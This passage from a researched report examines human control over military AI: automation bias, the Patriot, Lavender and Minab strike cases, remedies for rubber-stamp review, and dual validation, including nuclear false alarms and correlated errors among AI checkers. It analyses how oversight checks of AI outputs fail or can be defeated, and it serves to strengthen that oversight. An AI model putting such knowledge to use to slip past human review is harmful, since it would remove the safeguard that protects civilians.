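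The lack of emotion is also less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-5.2 feels no panic, yet a deadline changed its behaviour in Payne's games. A software fault can also appear in every copy of a weapon on the same day, whereas the damage from a soldier who loses control is usually confined to one place. Arkin has been more cautious than many who cite his work, and has supported a moratorium until the machines can meet the standard.

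### Which kind of control each argument supports

The case for requiring human approval of each strike is strongest when the target is a person and civilians are nearby. Under the legal argument, approval is required when the facts could change between the order and the impact and the weapon could not detect the change. The dignity argument also supports approval, for those who accept it. The risk of escalation is a separate reason to require approval for nuclear weapons, where decisions are few and a mistake could be irreversible. None of these arguments applies to the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles.

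For conventional forces, the escalation argument supports supervision rather than approval of each shot, because approving shots at the machines' pace would not slow the fighting. Leaders need points at which the fighting stops unless they choose to continue, and limits on where and how long a weapon can operate so that it cannot do much before they can intervene. Under the legal argument, supervision is also enough at sea or high in the air, provided that someone has checked the area and can call the weapon back if conditions there change.

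The responsibility argument supports holding a named commander accountable and using only weapons predictable enough that blaming the commander is fair. It does not require approval of each strike, although approval makes it easier to identify who is accountable.

The power argument supports spreading authority among several people who can refuse, especially authority over any force that a government could turn on its own citizens. Merely requiring a human to approve, supervise or answer for the use of force does not fit this argument well, because a single obedient official can do all three.

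## When human approval is not a real check

A rule that someone must approve each strike does little to protect civilians unless that person sometimes refuses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes refusal rarer. It can lead an officer to make errors of commission, such as approving a wrong target when evidence against it is available on another screen, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because the software raised no alarm.

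A reviewer who always defers to the software adds no check, and every mistake the software makes goes through with a person's approval. Deferring is still often sensible. If the software is right nine times in ten and the reviewer seven times in ten, a reviewer who always defers will do better than one who never does.

### How the bias arises

Busy people stop checking the parts of a job that a machine seems to handle. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers flew a simple simulator and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and occasionally failed. The volunteers caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

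Past success makes this worse, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested volunteers on a task that resembled baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Better targeting software may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

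Many reviewers also have nothing to check the output against. An officer who sees only a map pin, a category and a confidence score can confirm that the entry is complete, but not that it is accurate. The officer would need a source the system did not use to make the recommendation, such as a recent photograph of the building.

Fear of blame also encourages reviewers to approve. A reviewer who approves a bad target shares responsibility with the software's makers, the analysts and the commander, but one who rejects a good target may have to explain alone why a rocket crew survived to fire again. Usually nobody learns which rejections were right, so reviewers get little credit for caution.

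### What the experiments found

The classic study, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, also used a flight simulator. Some students had only ordinary gauges, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

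Students in a simulator have little at stake, so evidence from professionals matters more. In a German experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Wrong advice misled the experienced radiologists much less often, but still on many of the images.

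Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short briefing on a new targeting tool could therefore leave staff at the level of knowledge where automation bias is strongest, though the study tested members of the public on a simple task rather than officers on a real one.

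A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. This is the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and it counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a screen shows them. The paper credits training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, with reducing the risk. But it also warns that decision-support systems can do harm through choices made high up in an organisation, even if no individual operator is biased. If an officer has only twenty seconds per target, knowing exactly how unreliable the tool is will not make the review useful.

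Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that standard evaluations of AI models do not adequately measure how people under stress use a model's output, or how their skills fade as they rely on it. Many language models are also tuned to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to them.

### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not get through. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming for them.

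A British board of inquiry found several causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, and a battery that was cut off from the wider picture of the airspace. It also faulted the training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board thought that if the battery crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because it was changing course.

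Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screens showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire, so the crew had in effect approved a shot without meaning to.

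The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. The board also noted that with some 60 Patriot units deployed and 41,000 sorties flown, the radars had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for something else, so even a tiny error rate was likely to result in a death.

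Official investigators established these facts, which makes Patriot the best documented of the cases here. Automation bias was one of several causes. The crew also had no working identification signal and no link to anyone who knew where the Tornado was.

### Lavender

The evidence on Lavender is of a different kind. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, two Israeli outlets, that the Israeli army was using a system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, none of them named. They alleged the following:

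- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.
- The army checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, then approved its use anyway.
- Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
- Superiors pressed them constantly for more targets.

One officer described adding no value as a human beyond a stamp of approval.

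The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could lawfully attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is. They conflict less than they seem to on the quality of review, because the army described its rules and the officers described their daily work. An army can require analysts to examine each target independently and still give them only 20 seconds to do it. Records of how long reviewers spent and how often they refused would settle the matter, but the army has not published any. Until it does, the 10 percent and the 20 seconds remain allegations, though they are fairly specific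 and come from people who said they had done the work.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relates that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

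A preliminary US military inquiry reached a similar view of who was responsible and blamed outdated intelligence, according to Just Security. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, painted it bright colours and added playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target.

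#### The part AI played

The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by late October 2026. Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report, which cited people involved in the internal review. They said the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The system, made by the American software company Palantir, is a much larger descendant of the Project Maven software that picked out objects in drone footage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposes how to carry out the attack.

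*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the reported failures. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's reporting in more detail, dates one such finding to 2019. With more than 1,000 targets to strike in 24 hours, staff at US Central Command used Maven to do in minutes work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the school, and they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, which would be a textbook error of omission if the account is right.

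Most of the people who might have caught the mistake had gone. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon once had about 200 staff working to reduce civilian harm, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to Erfan, fewer than 20 remained, Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. American targeting also has an optional step, called vetting, that checks the underlying intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

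Other accounts suggest that the software was not to blame. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, cites CNN as reporting that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. If that is true, some people saw a correct warning and overrode it, which is not automation bias. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion rather than a finding.

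Claude's role is even less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive admitted to not knowing whether or how the military had used the model to select targets in Iran. No published evidence connects Claude to the school.

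The evidence that AI played a part comes from anonymous insiders, who say that Maven recommended the site and that staff trusted the recommendation too much. Nobody has reported that software ordered or launched the strike. The original error was human and years old, and such errors also happen without AI. In May 1999, for example, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building and military databases failed to show the embassy's current address. Maven's most likely contribution was speed, because it let a small staff approve a huge list without opening most of the files.

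Better image recognition would not have helped much at Minab either, because the reported fault was a wrong label on a building whose location everyone knew. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. That gap is a good reason for people to check Maven's object identifications, but it concerns a different kind of error from the one reported at Minab.

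#### The September hearing

The Pentagon's findings were still unpublished when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington on 16 September. The five witnesses came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Bloomberg's account, published a few days later, gave a concrete example of this problem.

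One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has since argued that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, but the war still had no conclusive outcome nearly nine months after it began.

One terrible strike does not show how often AI-assisted review fails. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. Better figures may not exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when campaigners asked about civilian deaths in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon replied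 that it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

### The review load: an illustrative calculation

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. These numbers are invented, but the error rate and the shorter review time match the allegations about Lavender.

| Time per recommendation | Total review time | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
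|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |

If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 30 percent of the errors let 70 through. Even if they never reject a correct target, about 7 percent of the 970 targets they approve are wrong, down from 10 percent before review. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors would let 10 through, or about 1 percent of the approved list.

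Ten-minute reviews are feasible even during a war. Reviewing 1,000 strikes would take 167 hours, which 21 analysts could complete in a day, and they would be few compared with the crews, planners and mechanics needed for the strikes. Over the first month in Iran, the 13,000 targets came to about 430 a day, which nine or ten reviewers could have handled at ten minutes each.

However, a longer review does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch more errors. The database entry for the Minab school wrongly listed it as a military facility, so spending ten minutes reading the entry would not have exposed the error. Spending two minutes on a recent satellite image would have been far more useful.

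### Remedies

How long a force can delay depends on the target. Planners can review a building weeks before a war, and the Minab site had been in American databases for years. A Patriot crew with one minute to act cannot write down its reasons. For such a crew, the useful work happens beforehand, by narrowing the criteria for what counts as a missile and including false alarms in training.

#### Caps on volume

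A cap limits how many strike recommendations the software may release in a day. The simplest version bases the cap on staffing. If each review takes ten minutes, ten reviewers working eight hours can handle 480 recommendations, so the software releases no more than 480 a day unless the commander adds reviewers.

The evidence for caps is indirect. Parasuraman's volunteers caught nearly all the failures when they had one job and far fewer when they had three, but nobody has published a trial of a cap on real targeting. A cap slows targeting more obviously than any other remedy, since everything above the cap waits. If Feldstein is right about pace and victory, commanders may lose less by waiting than they expect. A cap would still be dangerous in a defensive emergency, when an enemy is firing from hundreds of places at once, so it needs an exception, which commanders will be tempted to use.

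#### Minimum review time

Software can refuse an approval until a set time has passed. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a related idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked about 200 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from an AI. In some versions of the task, people had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the AI's explanations did. Participants liked them less, which suggests that tired officers would look for ways round them.

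In the table, increasing review time from 20 seconds to 10 minutes multiplies the work by 30. A minimum time also doesn't help if reviewers spend it on something else. Its best use is to stop commanders from demanding 20-second reviews.

#### Evidence before the recommendation

Under this rule, the reviewer sees the imagery and the intercepts and records a judgment before learning what the software suggested. This directly addresses commission errors, because the reviewer has no recommendation to defer to yet. Someone at Central Command would also have seen a picture of a playground, if the file contained current imagery.

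In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had some veterinary radiologists give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The rule also gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save, because a person has to do the analysis from scratch. A force could apply it to a random tenth of the recommendations. For 1,000 recommendations, that means 100 blind reviews, or about 17 hours of work. If disagreement rose, commanders would know that the rest of the list needed a closer look.

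#### Planted errors

Airport security software already inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets. A version for military targeting might insert a school labelled as a barracks and tell the reviewer straight away if they missed it.

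Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 recommendations would increase review time by only 5 percent. The main danger is that a planted target might reach a weapon, so the system would need a reliable way to remove every planted target after review. The planted errors must also be realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognise only those. Commanders would learn what share of wrong recommendations their reviewers catch, a figure missing from all three cases above.

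#### Recorded reasons

Reviewers can also be required to write down what evidence they looked at and why they agreed or refused. In a 2000 follow-up study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A written reason also protects a reviewer who refuses, because it shows later that the refusal was reasonable given what they knew.

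Writing 1,000 reasons at one minute each would take about 17 hours. When this check fails, it is usually because reviewers paste the same sentence into every file. Asking for a specific fact, such as the date of the most recent image, makes that harder, and a truthful answer might have stopped the strike at Minab. Investigators can also inspect the records afterwards, including to check whether AI contributed to a strike at all.

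#### More software

The US military has so far responded to the Minab school strike by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection.

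This adds almost no delay, and software that compared old labels with new imagery could well have flagged the school. But staff at Central Command reportedly already believed that Maven would flag bad data. Now that it has a feature for doing so, they have more reason to assume that unflagged data is sound. The new check is most useful if it uses evidence that the original recommendation did not, and if someone still opens the file when no flag appears.

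## Dual validation: requiring two independent checks

Under dual validation, nobody may act on an AI system's output until two separate checks agree. US Central Command added a second check to its targeting after the Minab strike. Nuclear forces have used similar rules since the Cold War, and their experience is the best guide to when a second check is worthwhile.

The phrase has no settled definition in law, military doctrine or AI research, and most people who propose something like it call it something else. It can refer to at least four arrangements:

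- two people must both approve
- two kinds of sensor must both detect the same thing
- two AI models must give the same answer
- an AI system and a person must agree

The European Union's AI Act bars users of a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, from acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match is most likely to lead to someone being detained.

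Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes similar checks for American military language models, though it doesn't use the term "dual validation". An officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve any output used in a crisis and log the prompt, the answer and a short justification. Propaganda and other influence material would need approval from the operator and then from a review board with experts on AI and information warfare.

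### Two people

The US Air Force's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, so that one person cannot launch a weapon by accident or out of malice.

When a launch order reaches a Minuteman missile crew, its two officers compare the order's code with a sealed code kept in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, each officer inserts a key and they turn the keys together. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Under normal conditions, a second crew in another underground centre must do the same before a missile leaves its silo.

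These steps establish that an order is genuine but do not test whether it is sane. Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975. The president can give the order without anyone's agreement, so the rule restrains everyone in the chain of command except the president.

Intelligence agencies use the rule against insiders. After Edward Snowden copied a huge number of secret files in 2013, the head of the National Security Agency said it would require two people for certain work by system administrators. Applied to AI targeting, the rule could stop a single officer from adding a personal enemy to a strike list. It would be much less effective against an honest mistake, because two officers who read the same wrong database entry will probably both approve it.

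### Two kinds of sensor

Missile warning systems have to deal with honest mistakes every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate, describes how the United States tried to filter them out. Satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then track the missile, within minutes of launch if it comes from a submarine and several minutes later if it comes from a silo in the Soviet Union. A silo-launched missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves some time to compare the satellite and radar data.

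Specialists call this dual phenomenology, because the two sensors rely on different physical effects. Few things can cause a false alarm in both. In 1960, echoes from the Moon triggered a missile attack warning at a radar in Greenland, but the Moon doesn't look like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite. A sunlit cloud can resemble rocket exhaust, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a warhead.

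In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held thousands of routine conferences and 147 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four incidents reached the next level of conference, which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the last level, which would have included the president. The four causes were a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, a Soviet training launch, and two that did not involve the sensors, a simulated attack and a faulty computer chip.

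US Strategic Command still uses dual phenomenology to assess how serious a possible launch is, according to the Nautilus Institute. Other nuclear powers may have less protection. The physicist Theodore Postol told Washington Monthly that Russia lacks satellites good enough to back up its radars. China has both satellites and radars, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably does not require both to confirm an attack before launching, though they acknowledge that secrecy around China's system makes this hard to know.

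### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber force. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him on board.

Software that simulated an attack, which was being used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. The usual explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion.

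The second check was the sensors. After six minutes, the satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided against retaliation. The check worked because the simulated attack had entered the system after the point where the sensor data came in, so it did not affect the raw data. The matching screens in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington did not confirm the attack, since one computer was feeding all of them.

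Seven months later a chip worth 46 cents failed in the equipment that passed NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the line, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June 1980 two missiles, then more, appeared on the display at the bomber headquarters, and the duty officer there ordered crews to start their engines.

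Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They could tell because the direct sensor feeds showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. Before the incident, the bomber force's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor feed.

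Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his view. This was plausible, since in March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them produced a track unusual enough to be among the four serious incidents. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real missiles.

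### Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that an American missile had been launched from Montana. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where staff validated such warnings before sending them to the main warning centre.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what probably happened. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, a missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors, producing a bright infrared glow much like a missile's exhaust.

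Petrov had no useful second sensor. Soviet radars could detect a warhead only once it had risen over the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, while the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning. Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual, but they could not yet have detected a real attack. Petrov's superiors were apparently calling him for information. He decided that the warning was false because the satellites were new and, he reasoned, nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and had not.

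The second check in this case was Petrov's knowledge of what an American first strike ought to look like, which the satellite could not measure. His reasoning was good, but he was also lucky. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens four years earlier was full-scale, exactly what Petrov expected of a real war. If the Soviet fault had produced a picture like that, his best reason for doubting the warning would have become a reason to believe it.

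The next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites used infrared sensors, so this was not dual phenomenology, but sunlight could not blind both at once, which addressed the fault behind the alarm. Whether two checks are independent therefore depends on which cause of error they are meant to guard against.

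### The arithmetic of agreement

Two checks might each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 days. If their errors are independent, the chance that both raise one on a given day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is about once in 2,700 years.

Two checks can raise a false alarm for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If each check has one false alarm per 1,000 days, and 5 percent of those have a cause that sets off both checks, joint false alarms come about once in 20,000 days, or 55 years. That is about fifty times as often as if the checks were independent.

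Requiring agreement also means missing more real threats. If each check independently detects 95 percent of them, both detect only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent, so the pair misses 9.75 percent. The table compares this with other rules. Errors are assumed to be independent except in the third row, where only the false alarms are correlated.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
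| One check alone | 1 in 1,000 days | 5% |
| Both checks must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 days | 9.75% |
| Both must agree, and 5% of false alarms share a cause | about 1 in 20,000 days | 9.75% |
| Either check is enough | about 1 in 500 days | 0.25% |
| Two out of three must agree | about 1 in 330,000 days | 0.7% |

Requiring two out of three checks to agree gives few false alarms and few misses, but the third check must be as independent as the first two, and such checks are hard to find. If 5 percent of false alarms set off all three checks, the false alarm rate goes back to about one in 20,000 days, and adding more checks barely helps once most of the remaining false alarms have a shared cause.

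### Two AI models

A second AI model is the cheapest second check available. It produces an answer in seconds and isn't affected by fatigue. A military could buy models from two rival companies and act only when both models agree. This is a good plan if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models mostly don't make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

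*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two such models would provide the equivalent of about 1.4 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

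The pattern also holds in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen had predicted about 2.3 percent from how often pairs of models failed together. No voting rule can select the right answer when every model is wrong. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

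Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

#### From correlation to joint error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects these correlations to the risk. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the rate at which both accept it is

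p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would accept a false claim if their errors were independent. The second is the increase caused by their tendency to make the same mistakes. Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 percent. If the weaker checker repeats every mistake of the better one, both accept 5 percent, ten times as many, and the weaker checker adds no protection.

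Real pairs fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and, using one way of reading the models' internal states, found a correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. Putting 0.26 into the formula gives a joint rate of 2.2 percent in the example. The second checker would then expose about 56 percent of the better one's errors, compared with 90 percent for an independent checker.

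The effect is much larger for rare errors. With a correlation of 0.26, two checks that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 days would do so together about once in 3,800 days, or roughly every ten years. If the checks were independent, this would happen about every 2,700 years. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from factual claims and nobody has published one for missile warnings.

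In the study, using models from different companies lowered the correlation between them but had little effect on the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by one method and rose slightly by another. Accuracy mattered more, so a buyer choosing a second model should give it more weight than whether the model comes from a different company.

#### A test that needs no answer key

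In war, people often don't know which answers were right until much later, if ever. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "this building is in military use" and "this building is not in military use". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and anyone can see this without visiting the building. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

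This test caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that answers both that a school is a barracks and that it is not a school.

None of these experiments used military images or warning data, and most of the models are no longer the latest. Newer models make fewer errors, including fewer shared ones, but Kim and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent. A second model is best used as an inexpensive way to flag cases that someone should check again, since its agreement strengthens the case only slightly.

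### An AI system and a person

Most armed forces already claim to have this arrangement. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, the Israeli army uses AI systems only to help in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, people later corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. If staff follow these procedures, each attack gets more than two checks. But the officers who spoke about Lavender alleged that the first human check often took 20 seconds.

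A human second checker can phone someone, ask for a new photograph or notice that a request makes no sense, and people's errors overlap less with one another than the models' errors do. Automation bias removes much of this advantage, because deferring to the software pushes the correlation in the formula towards its maximum.

Petrov and the American officers of 1980 did not defer to their warning systems, and it helped that they had other data to check or other knowledge to reason from. An officer whose only source is the AI system's own summary can approve it but has little basis for checking it.

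### How two checks become one

Two checks most commonly lose their independence by sharing data. The old Minab entry would have misled a second analyst or model too. Adding reviewers or software doesn't fix this. Someone has to draw a diagram of where each check gets its information and look for shared sources.

AI can merge lines of evidence that used to be separate. Chinese researchers are working on software that combines readings from several sensors into one verdict on whether a missile is coming. This reduces noise and lets the system keep working if one sensor fails. But Richter and Tom warn that officers may no longer be able to trace the verdict to a particular sensor, or use radar and satellite readings to check each other. They suggest exploring a safer design in which separate AI systems assess the data from each type of sensor and people compare the results.

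Showing the second checker the first answer also weakens independence, because it makes agreement more likely, as happened with the veterinary radiologists. Software can prevent this at almost no cost by hiding each answer until both are in. This precaution matters more when the checkers differ in rank, because a captain who can see that a colonel has already approved the target is unlikely to assess it independently.

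Time pressure weakens every version of dual validation. On 3 October 1979 an American radar wrongly reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his account of wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Four or five minutes is barely enough time to check the warning against another sensor, let alone to discuss why the two might differ.

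Governments can create this pressure for themselves. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and later critic of American nuclear policy, argued that safeguards weakened once war plans in the late 1970s included launching before an incoming attack landed. China may be making a similar choice. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. It found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, unlike their American counterparts. More recently, a Chinese research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

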